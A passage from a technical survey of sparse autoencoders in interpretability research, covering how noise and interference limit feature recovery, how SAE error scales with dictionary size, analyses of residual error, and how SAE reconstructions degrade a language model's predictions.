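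The theorem is more useful as a warning than as a prediction. If the signal is bounded, $B$ needs on the order of $p^2 d$ latents, which is about 67 million for 512 features in 256 dimensions. The advantage $k\sigma^2$ is also small, at 0.005 in the worked example. The guaranteed distance between the true features and their nearest entries in $B$ is only of order $\sigma^2$, so it shrinks as the noise decreases.

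In the paper's experiments, Chidambaram and colleagues found that training harmed feature recovery in much smaller dictionaries. They trained dictionaries of 200 to 1,000 entries on data with 200 random features in 100 dimensions, five active at once, using a greedy search for the codes instead of an encoder. The signal had a length of about 1, and in the noisiest setting the noise had a variance of 0.01 per dimension. In that setting, training made recovery worse for every dictionary with more than 200 entries, even when the dictionary started with all the true features in it.

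They then varied the noise for the largest dictionary. Standard training recovered the features almost perfectly at a noise variance of 0.0001, but recovery deteriorated as the variance rose to 0.01. The floor formula implies that the correct dictionary would leave about 1% of the total unreconstructed at the lowest noise level and nearly half at the highest. Standard training therefore recovered the features when the unavoidable loss was small but failed when it was large. Memorisation may explain part of the failure, since the largest dictionary had 1,000 entries, as many as there were training points.

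#### Holding out dimensions instead of data points

Chidambaram and colleagues also tested a remedy that hides part of each data point. The search for a code uses 90 of the 100 dimensions, and the training loss measures only how well that code predicts the other 10. Noise in the hidden dimensions is independent of noise in the visible ones, so fitting the visible noise does not improve the prediction. With this change, recovery from the true starting point stayed almost constant as the dictionary grew, and at low noise the method did no worse than ordinary training.

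Their Theorem 3.6 supports the idea for Gaussian feature strengths and nearly orthogonal directions. As the signal grows relative to the noise, the masked loss of the true dictionary approaches the lowest possible value, which is still not zero because the noise in the hidden dimensions is unpredictable. The method also requires noise to be independent across dimensions, which is a natural choice for artificial data but an extra assumption for other data.

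### When noise leaves the true dictionary recoverable

L1-penalised dictionary learning can still have a local minimum close to the true dictionary when the data contain random noise. *Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) gives conditions under which this holds, assuming that the learned dictionary is the same size as the true one and that an ideal search finds the codes.

The true directions must overlap little enough that, for any direction, the absolute cosines with any $k$ others add up to at most $\tfrac14$. Every active feature must have at least some minimum strength, and the penalty $\lambda$ can be at most a quarter of that minimum. The noise must be bounded and small relative to the signal. A further condition on how feature strengths vary, combined with the others, limits the number of features to roughly the square of the number of dimensions. Gribonval and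 colleagues think this limit probably comes from their method of proof.

The penalty must be large enough to prevent noise from activating the wrong entries, but small enough to preserve the weakest real feature. Such a penalty exists only if the noise is small enough compared with that feature.

Noise also limits how close the guaranteed minimum can be to the true dictionary. If the directions overlap, the guaranteed distance cannot fall below an amount that grows with the noise and the overlap, even with unlimited data. This limit disappears for orthogonal features. If the noise vector is always shorter than a quarter of the weakest feature's strength, and at most one feature in 64 is active, unlimited data gives a local minimum exactly at the true dictionary. The loss there is well above zero because the noise and the penalty both remain.

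These guarantees don't cover even the simple worked example. Its feature strengths go down to zero, so they have no positive minimum. Among 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, the five closest to a typical direction have absolute cosines with it that sum to about 0.9, more than three times the limit. The number of data points the theorem requires grows as $d p^3$, which is about 34 billion before any constant factor. SAEs have recovered features from noiseless data of this shape, so the conditions are sufficient but far from necessary.

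The result guarantees only a local minimum. Training may never reach it, and a different dictionary may have a lower loss. The result is therefore compatible with that of Chidambaram and colleagues, whose dictionaries are also much larger than the true one.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* notes that recovering a unique code from noisy observations requires a dictionary with low overlap or restricted isometry, and that it is poorly understood whether trained SAEs meet these classical conditions. Its Theorem 3.2 shows that, without them, some dictionaries allow two different encoders to reconstruct equally well while activating different latents on the same inputs. Even a perfectly reproducible dictionary would not determine the codes in that case.

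### Recent experiments with random noise

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary random noise directly, and the clearest ones don't use SAEs. Toy data for SAEs usually has no noise. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, for example, the comparison with TopK uses 4,096 features in 128 dimensions, and each data point is exactly the sum of three features.

*Multi-Dictionary Learning for Low Rank Sparse Coding* (2025) learns pairs of dictionaries from artificial data with 30 non-zero coefficients per sample. The noise ranges from 0.1% of the signal's energy to about 63% (signal-to-noise ratios of 30 to 2 decibels). The experiment measures the fit to the noisy data and to the clean signal separately, and compares the learned directions with the true ones at the highest noise level. The paper suggests that its low-rank constraint on the codes, which an ordinary SAE lacks, filters noise.

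*Variational Garrote for Sparse Inverse Problems* (2026) shows most directly the conflict between reducing the error on the noisy data and reducing the error on the clean signal. The methods it tests use a fixed dictionary of cosine waves and only have to find sparse codes for noisy signals. It tests ten noise levels, the highest as strong as the signal. With strong regularisation, both errors are high. As the regularisation weakens, the error on the noisy data becomes small, but the error on the clean signal starts to rise and then levels off at a value that depends mainly on the noise. The lowest loss therefore doesn't give the best reconstruction of the clean signal.

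Neither paper shows what a one-pass encoder does with random noise. An experiment could test this by adding noise of known variance $\sigma^2$ to one of the existing toy data sets, training SAEs at several values of L0, and comparing their loss with $\sigma^2(d-k)$. It would also separate two effects of the simple encoder. The encoder's errors keep the loss up, but because it cannot search, it may also fit less noise than a better method would.

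### Noise added during training

Researchers can also add noise to an SAE's inputs to encourage sparse codes. The noise reaches the reconstruction only through active latents, each of which passes on some of the noise in its input. If the noise has variance $s^2$ per dimension and the active latents match $k$ orthogonal features, the noise adds about $k s^2$ to the expected error. The hand-built SAE with two latents per neuron passes on all the noise, which adds $d s^2$, or about fifty times as much for $d = 256$ and $k = 5$. Added noise therefore works like a penalty on the number of active latents.

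Bricken (2023) reports that adding random Gaussian noise to the data was enough to produce sparse activations in networks without an L1 penalty. The units also came to respond to image patterns like those that activate neurons in the brain's visual system.

In an appendix to its 2022 report, Conjecture tested whether the method also finds true features. It did, given the right amount of noise. This test was easier than the main one because all the features fired equally often and independently of each other.

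Sharkey, Braun and Millidge found that added noise and the L1 penalty hardly affected each other, though they had hoped a little noise would widen the range of penalties that worked. The range of suitable noise levels was narrower than the range of suitable penalties, and recovery with noise was usually very slightly worse than with the penalty alone. They left noise out of their main experiments because it would have been another setting to tune, and results were more sensitive to it than to the penalty.

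This result is not evidence that SAEs recover features from noisy data, because the reconstruction target was clean and the loss floor from random noise did not apply. Noise with a variance of 0.001 would add about 0.005 to the loss if it were only in the input, compared with a floor of 0.251 when the same noise is part of the target.

### Interference in a large benchmark

Researchers have studied interference much more than random noise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built *SynthSAEBench* to test SAEs on artificial data with more of the structure they expect in language models. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once and no random noise. Each feature's highest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b,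 since overlap depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features.

A few features fire often and most fire rarely. Two thirds of all features belong to hierarchies that extend up to three levels below the root. In these hierarchies, a child can fire only when its parent does, and siblings never fire together. Other features have weak random correlations. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs for language models are also too small.

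They trained five kinds of SAE on 200 million data points each, with L0 between 15 and 45 and five random starts per setting. Besides explained variance, they measured how closely latents matched different true features, and how well each latent's firing predicted that of its closest feature. They scored the predictions with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's firings that the latent detects.

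#### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on both measures of recovery despite poor reconstruction. In this benchmark, their nested dictionaries contain the first 128, 512, 2,048 and finally all 4,096 latents, and the training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all four. This pushes the first 128 latents towards common, general features. For example, a "pet" latent among them must still activate on dogs even if a larger dictionary has a separate "dog" latent, because the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct dogs without it. The full dictionary reconstructs less accurately because training also minimises the errors of the three smaller ones.

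The best Matryoshka SAE reached an F1 score of only about 0.88. Linear classifiers that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. So a linear readout can recover most of the information from the activations, but the SAEs extract only part of it.

BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well and fell between the extremes. The rankings for recovery and reconstruction mostly stayed the same when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the hierarchy. When feature strengths varied widely, however, standard L1 SAEs matched the true directions best, and they could not explain why.

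#### Matching-pursuit SAEs

Matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. They replace the one-pass encoder with a step-by-step search. The method finds the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left:

$$r_0 = x, \qquad l_t = \arg\max_i\, d_i^\top r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_{l_t}^\top r_t)\, d_{l_t}.$$

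After $k$ steps, $r_k$ is the reconstruction error.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then increased the interference by reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the features overlap more, while keeping L0 at 25. Explained variance fell for every other kind of SAE. It rose for matching pursuit even though its directions and firings matched the true features less well, so the loss alone would have wrongly suggested that it did better on the harder data.

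Geometry probably explains much of this, as it did for the wrong dictionaries in Korznikov and colleagues' data. By the same optimistic estimate, 25 latents chosen from a random dictionary of 4,096 could remove about 73% of a vector's squared length in 256 dimensions, but only 19% in 1,536. Good fits are therefore easier to find in fewer dimensions, whether or not the dictionary's directions are right.

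Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that more expressive encoders can easily overfit interference, which may be why the simple encoder is hard to beat. The evidence supports this for matching pursuit with too few latents, but it doesn't show that searching for codes is harmful in general. ConSDL also searches, and it did well on Choi and colleagues' noiseless data, although that data had independent features and no hierarchy. Testing a matching-pursuit SAE with all 16,384 latents would help separate the effect of the search from the effect of having too few latents.

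#### Interference does not set a floor

Overfitting to interference differs from overfitting to random noise because interference comes from real features, so a perfect decoder could in principle account for all of it. By the compressed sensing rule of thumb, recovering 34 active features out of 16,384 takes about 210 dimensions, and the benchmark has 768. With the full dictionary and the correct codes, the loss would be zero, and ConSDL's loss was nearly zero on Choi and colleagues' easiest data.

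For an SAE with 4,096 latents, the omitted features can look much like random noise. They are mostly rare and point in thousands of different directions, so no small group of latents can account for them. The loss from omitted features can fall as the dictionary grows and they gain latents of their own, but even a correct dictionary leaves a loss of $\sigma^2(d-k)$ from random noise at any width.

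## The error that remains in sparse autoencoders trained on language models

A language model's true features are unknown, so researchers have to infer what an SAE's remaining error consists of. They have measured how the error changes as dictionaries grow, split it into parts, and compared trained SAEs with ones built partly from random numbers.

### Does the loss head to zero as dictionaries grow?

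In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on activations from GPT-4, running each until its loss stopped improving. They measured the loss as the share of variance left unexplained. For $n$ latents with $k$ active per input, their fit, with the constants multiplied out, is

$$L(n,k) \approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The first term is a power law that falls towards zero as the dictionary width $n$ grows, and the second does not depend on $n$. The table shows what the formula implies at three levels of sparsity.

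| Active latents $k$ | Constant term | Widening needed to halve the other term | Predicted loss at 16 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.20 | 71 times | 0.30 |
| 128 | 0.18 | 23 times | 0.23 |
| 512 | 0.16 | 12 times | 0.19 |

At $k = 32$, two thirds of the predicted loss at 16 million latents comes from the constant. Halving the remaining third would take more than a billion latents.

The constant surprised Gao and colleagues. A language model can't predict text perfectly, so its loss has a floor, but an autoencoder receives its target as input, and an arbitrarily large one could reproduce it exactly. They kept the constant because the fit was substantially worse without it. They hypothesize that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, with unstructured noise as the extreme case. To see how noise would behave, they trained SAEs on random 768-dimensional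 Gaussian data. The loss fell with an exponent of only $-0.04$, compared with about $-0.26$ on GPT-2 Small activations of similar dimension.

With an exponent of $-0.04$, a dictionary ten times wider has 9% less error, and halving the error takes a dictionary about 33 million times wider. Over any range of sizes that a laboratory can train, such a component would look constant even though it is slowly falling. The constant is therefore good evidence that the loss will not get close to zero at practical sizes with this training method, but it is not evidence that the loss has a lower limit above zero.

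The fit also doesn't show that the slow component is noise. Errors from the one-pass encoder could produce the same bend in the curve, and so could active features that the SAE leaves out because it can use only $k$ latents. The constant shrinks as $k$ grows, which is consistent with omitted features, although the extra latents could also be fitting noise. The size of the constant is uncertain too. Gao and colleagues fitted a separate curve for the best loss at a given amount of computing power, and its constant is 0.09. The two fits should agree when computing power is unlimited, but the first gives at least 0.16 for every $k$ in the table.

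*The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes the constant as variance that no dictionary can capture at a given L0, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. It notes that the law came from a single layer, five sixths of the way through the network, and reports that the geometry of the activations predicts how scaling differs between layers. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) models dictionary width together with the diversity of the training activations and lists a plateau in explained variance for each dictionary size, so more varied data alone probably won't remove the error either. Reducing the error may also get harder as language models grow. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger SAEs to reach the same error, and that the SAEs' loss fell more slowly with width.

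### Features that form curves and surfaces

The scaling arguments so far treat each feature as one direction, but some features seem to need more than one. Engels and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the language models Mistral and Llama represent some related concepts, such as the days of the week, as points around a circle. A feature whose values form a curve or surface is called a feature manifold.

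Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model an SAE as dividing $N$ latents among features that don't overlap. If feature $i$ fires with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, the expected loss is $\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$. If every feature has one direction and one strength, each needs only one latent, and the SAE does best by learning the $N$ most common features. If feature frequencies also fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the error from the missing features falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, with no constant term.

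A manifold can use many more latents. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle, the latents divided the circle into ever shorter arcs, and the total loss kept falling slightly for dozens of latents. Suppose every feature behaves like this, with $L_i(n_i) = n_i^{-\beta}$. The best allocation gives feature $i$ a number of latents proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the common manifolds get most of the latents. The loss then falls as $N^{-\beta}$, while the number of features with any latent grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, a dictionary 100 times wider cuts the loss to about a third but covers only 46 times as many features. In a simulation where just one feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

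So the loss could keep falling towards zero while a growing share of the new latents represented features the SAE already had. The loss from a manifold with a very small $\beta$ would also be hard to distinguish from the constant in Gao and colleagues' fit.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs are in this regime, because nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a language model. They have one reason for optimism. When their toy points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped dividing up the manifold and the loss levelled off early. (That loss includes the L1 penalty, so the plateau is not necessarily reconstruction error.)

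### Splitting the error in two

Engels and colleagues examined the error itself, using 329 publicly available SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE they found the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the original activation:

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r(x).$$

They call $Bx$ the linear error and the remainder $r(x)$ the nonlinear error. They fitted $B$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000.

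The linear part of the error, meaning the part that a linear function of the activation can predict, accounted for 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and about half in a typical case. A linear function of the activation also predicted the error's squared length, explaining 70% to 95% of its variation for most SAEs. Shrinkage alone doesn't explain the linear part. Reconstructions were about 10% too short, but an error caused by shrinkage would point in the same direction as the activation, and the linear part had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activation.

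In the middle layers studied most closely, wider SAEs with the same L0 had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error, both on average and on individual tokens. In the other layers checked, nonlinear error also fell somewhat with width, though there were few SAEs to compare. An extrapolation from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B predicts that total error will level off above the nonlinear error, leaving some linear error at any width.

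Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense component. Under this model, the error contains the features that the SAE hasn't learned, the dense component, and the SAE's mistakes in estimating the features it has learned. They suggest that the linear part of the error is mostly the unlearned features and the dense component, and that the nonlinear part is mostly the estimation mistakes.

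#### When missing features count as linear

This reading depends on where the missing features lie. If they occupy directions that the SAE's own features never use, a matrix can pick them out perfectly and the error is entirely linear. At the other extreme, suppose the missing features are independent of the learned ones and spread over the same dimensions in the same proportions. If they make up a share $f$ of the variance, the best linear prediction of the error is simply $fx$. It explains a share $f$ of the error and leaves

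$$f - f^2 = f(1 - f)$$

of the total variance as nonlinear error. An SAE that missed 25% of the variance would then have an error that was 75% nonlinear, even if the error consisted only of unlearned features.

In an appendix, Engels and colleagues built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions and imitated a smaller SAE by leaving some of the directions out. The nonlinear error followed a parabola, highest in the middle, as $f(1-f)$ predicts, though they had expected it to stay flat. They concluded that random vectors are a poor stand-in for real features.

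A more realistic simulation worked better. They used a trained SAE's reconstructions as the data, removed some latents, and added known amounts of noise to the input or the output. Their estimate of the dense component correlated with the input noise at 0.98, and their estimate of introduced error correlated with the output noise at 0.90. So the split works if the language model features an SAE hasn't learned are arranged like the ones it has, which is plausible but unproven.

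#### Does the nonlinear part contain unlearned features?

Engels and colleagues tested this in two ways that don't rely on the split alone. One uses the squared length again. If a vector is a sum of nearly orthogonal features, and each feature's strength $w_i$ is either 0 or a fixed value $s_i$, then $w_i^2 = s_i w_i$. The squared length is then a linear function of the strengths, so a linear probe should predict it well. Linear probes predicted the squared length of the activations almost perfectly, but did notably worse on the nonlinear error than on the linear error.

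The other test involved training a new SAE on each part of the error from one SAE with about 16,000 latents, chosen because the two parts of its error were about the same size. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear part. Its latents were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable, according to automated scores.

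These results support the conclusion that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features, but a five-point gap is far from showing that it contains none. The second test is also hard to interpret because the original SAE's reconstruction linearly predicts 50% of the nonlinear error. Some of what the new SAE learned from that error may be the original SAE's mistakes on familiar features.

#### The encoder's share

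Engels and colleagues measured the encoder gap by recomputing the codes with gradient pursuit, a greedy search, using the same number of active latents for every input. The total unexplained variance fell by only 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear part hardly changed. By contrast, better codes removed more than half of the loss in Choi and colleagues' easiest toy data.

The encoder may still contribute to the error despite the small improvement. New codes may help little because the dictionary is bad, as in the harder toy data, and a greedy search may miss the best code. But the result rules out the possibility that these SAEs already have the right dictionaries and need only a better search to bring the loss close to zero at an L0 of about 60.

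### What the leftover error might be

At least five explanations are still in play. They are compatible with one another, and the real error probably has several sources.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Rare features not yet learned | Wider dictionaries keep reducing the error, through new latents that fire rarely and have clear meanings |
| Dense features, active on a large share of inputs | A few latents exempt from the sparsity limit remove much of the error |
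| Nonlinear features, including manifolds | New latents crowd into nearly parallel groups, or a curved decoder removes the error with the same number of variables |
| Noise | The leftover shrinks as slowly as Gaussian data does, and replacing it with a random sample of the same kind barely affects the model |
| Error introduced by the SAE | The leftover changes with the training method or L0, on the same activations |

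Rare features almost certainly account for some of the error, since its linear part shrinks as dictionaries widen. Dense features may contribute too. In GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues repeatedly found latents that tracked position in the text and were active on 35% to 40% of tokens, and another for repetitive text that was active on about 20%. The position latents looked as if they should have been active more often, but the TopK limit probably cut off their weaker values. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a small dense channel alongside the sparse code, which would directly test whether dense features contribute to the error.

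Noise needs a narrower meaning here than in toy data, because a language model computes its activations from the text by fixed rules, with nothing random apart from rounding. "Noise" can only mean variation with no structure that a dictionary could capture, or variation that the model doesn't use. Engels and colleagues found that the outputs of SAEs on neighbouring parts of the model predict between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, so at least that much of it has a traceable source.

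The nonlinear part of the error seems most likely to come from the SAE itself, and the sparsity limit may matter more than the encoder. Engels and colleagues found that nonlinear error falls as L0 rises but barely changes with width in the middle layers. An SAE that has to drop active features would behave this way, because choosing which ones to drop is a nonlinear operation and a wider dictionary doesn't relax the limit. Engels and colleagues' main comparisons use an L0 of about 60, well below Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate of 200 to 250 for a layer of the smaller Gemma model. If the larger model needs an L0 at least that high, much of this supposedly irreducible error would come from the choice of L0.

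### SAEs with random parts

All these explanations rest on the assumption that the part of the activation an SAE reconstructs consists of real features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by fixing parts of an SAE at random values and training the rest. One version has a fixed random decoder, so training can't change its dictionary. Another has a fixed random encoder, so the only way training can change when a latent fires is by moving its threshold. In a "soft-frozen" version, each dictionary direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

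They trained these versions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with fully trained SAEs. The best random version nearly matched the trained SAE on four tests:

- on explained variance, it scored 0.79 against 0.85;
- on interpretability, measured by how well one language model could use another's description of a latent to predict when it fires, 0.87 against 0.90;
- on sparse probing, here with a single latent per concept, 0.69 against 0.72;
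- on causal editing, which swaps latent values to change one fact about a subject and leave others alone, 0.73 against 0.72.

No single random version achieved all four scores. The table shows the BatchTopK results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.8 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
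| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Fixed decoder, random with the data's covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed decoder, uniformly random | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Fixed encoder, uniformly random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version gets close on explained variance, but it isn't very random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has essentially no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction, and they describe the movements during training as vanishingly small. But a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37°. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to a given feature has a cosine with it of only about 0.09, and moving that direction by 37° can raise the cosine to about 0.67. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a good deal about a feature, though it can't represent it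 exactly.

In the other rows, the SAE explains 43% of the variance when its directions are fixed and uniformly random, and 69% when training can move each direction by up to 18° (a cosine of 0.95). Small learned changes in direction therefore account for most of the difference between a random dictionary and a trained one.

Still, 43% is a lot for a dictionary that has learned nothing. The geometry that let wrong dictionaries do well on toy data applies here too. By the same optimistic estimate, 160 latents chosen well from 73,728 random ones could remove about 70% of a vector's squared length. An explained variance of 0.5 on a language model is therefore not evidence that the SAE has found features.

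The difference between 0.79 and 0.85 is also proportionally larger when expressed as loss. The soft-frozen SAE leaves over 40% more variance unexplained than the trained one, and the better of the two fixed decoders leaves nearly three times as much. Explained variance was the best of the measures for distinguishing trained SAEs from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between the two, across layers and models, and the trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21, and on editing in 20.

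The near-equal editing scores on Llama-3-8B mainly show that the edits hardly worked for any SAE. The score averages whether the targeted fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One SAE with a fixed decoder explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where the edits did work, the fixed decoders achieved only about a quarter of the trained SAE's improvement over 0.5.

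### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained ordinary TopK SAEs on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some had their weights from before training began, and others had weights redrawn at random to match the mean and variance of the trained weights. As a control, they also gave a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token's usual vector, which destroyed any link between the activations and the text.

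In many settings, SAEs on random models had explained variance and interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs on trained models, while the control did much worse. The scores were most similar for the larger models. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the language model learned.

An SAE trained on a random network may still have found real structure. Text is already sparse, because each position contains one token out of a large vocabulary. If an activation is a sparse sum $x = Dz$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same sparse code with different directions. A random network can preserve the structure of its input in this way. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can create sparsity. In a toy experiment, SAEs could describe Gaussian data much more sparsely after it had passed through a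 small random network. They leave open which effect dominates in transformers.

In random models, latents tended to fire on a single token, such as "trainers" or "small", whereas in trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Some of these broader latents still had accurate descriptions, including one that fired on phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues say the average scores fail to detect anything extra that SAEs learn from trained models, and they explicitly do not claim that there is nothing extra.

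### Reconstruction as evidence that features are real

Tests with random dictionaries show that an SAE can reconstruct much of an activation without having the right directions. Tests on random networks show that even the right directions might describe the text rather than anything the model learned to compute. To address the first problem, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the frozen versions alongside any new kind of SAE and reporting the gap on each measure. A loss figure is more informative when readers can compare it with the loss of a random dictionary of the same size and L0.

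Even a large gap does not establish what the features are, because blends of correlated features can also beat random directions. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends separately measuring reconstruction, sparsity, how well latents separate concepts, and the effect on the model's predictions.

None of these tests provides evidence about the exact, sparse fit that Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem requires. Even the best fully trained SAE left 11% of the variance unexplained with 160 latents active.

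## What happens when the reconstruction replaces the original activation

The variance that an SAE misses may or may not affect the language model's predictions. Researchers test this by running the model on ordinary text, replacing its activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, and measuring how much the predictions change. If they barely change, the reconstructions can stand in for the original activations.

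### The argument for a faithful replacement

Suppose a researcher wants to explain a model's answer by the features in an SAE's code. The SAE's input is the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The later layers receive information about the text only through these activations, so features that explain the answer must carry the information those layers use.

The argument's next premise is that if the model's answer changes when the reconstruction replaces the original activation, the reconstruction has lost or distorted some of that information. The last premise is that most explanations have to cover many layers, so they need many SAEs, whose errors can build up. If these premises are right, an SAE with a substantial error can't support a full explanation of what the model does.

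The argument has two gaps. First, a changed answer shows that the reconstruction is wrong, but the dictionary may still be right. In the toy experiments, SAEs with nearly perfect directions left a third of the variance unexplained. Second, the argument only requires the part of the error that affects later layers to approach zero, but squared error also includes the part that doesn't affect them.

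### Measuring the damage

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The simplest measure of the effect of replacing an activation with its reconstruction is the increase in average loss.

Many papers convert this increase into "loss recovered":

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

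$L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. In the residual stream, this erases everything the model has computed so far, so its predictions become about as bad as random guessing. This makes the denominator so large that almost any SAE scores well. For example, GPT-2 Small has a loss of about 3.1, and guessing uniformly among its 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. An SAE that raises the loss by 0.145 therefore scores 98%.

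Another way to judge the increase is to find the size of a smaller model with the same loss. Loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small increase in loss can cancel out the benefit of much of that compute. To see how the measures differ, suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable because text is unpredictable. Suppose also that the other 0.3 shrinks with training compute to the power $-0.15$, and that replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss to 12.

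| Loss with the SAE inserted | Loss recovered | Training compute of a model with equal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.03 | 99.7% | 53% of the original |
| 2.12 | 98.8% | 11% |
| 3.00 | 90% | Under 0.01% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, made the same kind of conversion for published SAEs. The best result he knew of was Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4, which had 16 million latents. He estimated that GPT-4 with this SAE inserted predicted about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. For most SAEs, he guessed that the equivalent fraction was between a hundredth and a tenth, or less. These figures are for inserting one SAE at one layer.

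The estimate depends on scaling curves, which are hard to fit, and many papers don't report enough to make the conversion. Equal loss also doesn't mean equal abilities. A large model degraded by the reconstruction may still have knowledge that no small model has, while failing at tasks that a small model does easily. But the estimate is a useful check on "loss recovered", because it shows that a model can score in the high nineties even after losing most of what training achieved.

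Both measures look only at the token that actually came next. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (2024), the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee points out that a substitution could leave that token's probability unchanged and still replace all the model's other top predictions. Gurnee prefers the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the original probabilities $P$ with the probabilities after the substitution, $Q$:

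$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the substitution is zero only if every probability stays the same. It weights the change in each token's log probability by the token's original probability, so changes to tokens that originally had very low probability count for little. If the model's original probabilities matched the true frequencies of the next token, the average increase in loss would equal the KL divergence. In practice the two differ, because the model's probabilities are sometimes wrong and the substitution can change how they are wrong.

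Errors can build up when SAEs are inserted at several layers. For small errors, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the model's logits, the scores from which it computes its probabilities. Suppose each of 12 SAEs alone would cause a KL divergence of 0.01. If their effects on the logits are unrelated, the total is about 0.12. If all 12 push the logits in the same direction, the logits change about 12 times as much, so the KL divergence is about 144 times as large, or 1.44. Errors can also overlap, since a second SAE does no further damage by omitting something the first has already removed. In GPT-2 Small, though, inserting an SAE at an early layer tends to make SAEs at later layers less accurate.

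### Gurnee's test on GPT-2

Gurnee tested whether an SAE's errors do more harm than other errors of the same size, using publicly available SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small and 2 million tokens of text. For each activation, Gurnee measured the distance to its reconstruction, then made a second substitute by moving the original activation the same distance in a random direction, so both substitutes had the same squared error.

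The reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random changes, depending on the layer. They also raised the next-token loss two to four times as much. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, probably because each one replaces a single layer's contribution instead of the running total.

Shrinkage was not the cause. Shortening the original activation to the length of its reconstruction had almost no effect on the predictions, and stretching the reconstruction to the correct length made it slightly worse. Gurnee also replaced the activation at only one token, in case related errors at different tokens were reinforcing one another, but the reconstructions were still more than twice as harmful in nearly every case.

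Individual reconstructions vary a lot around this average. When Gurnee compared them with 500 random changes to the same activation, many reconstructions were about as harmful as a typical random change, but many others were far worse. Tokens whose reconstructions were much more harmful than random changes at one layer tended to show the same gap at other layers, but Gurnee found no obvious pattern in which tokens these were.

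The result bears directly on the reconstruction loss. If an SAE's errors are systematic, Gurnee argued, reducing their size may not make the SAE more faithful to the model. For a small error $e$ the relation between the two is roughly

$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, e^\top H e,$$

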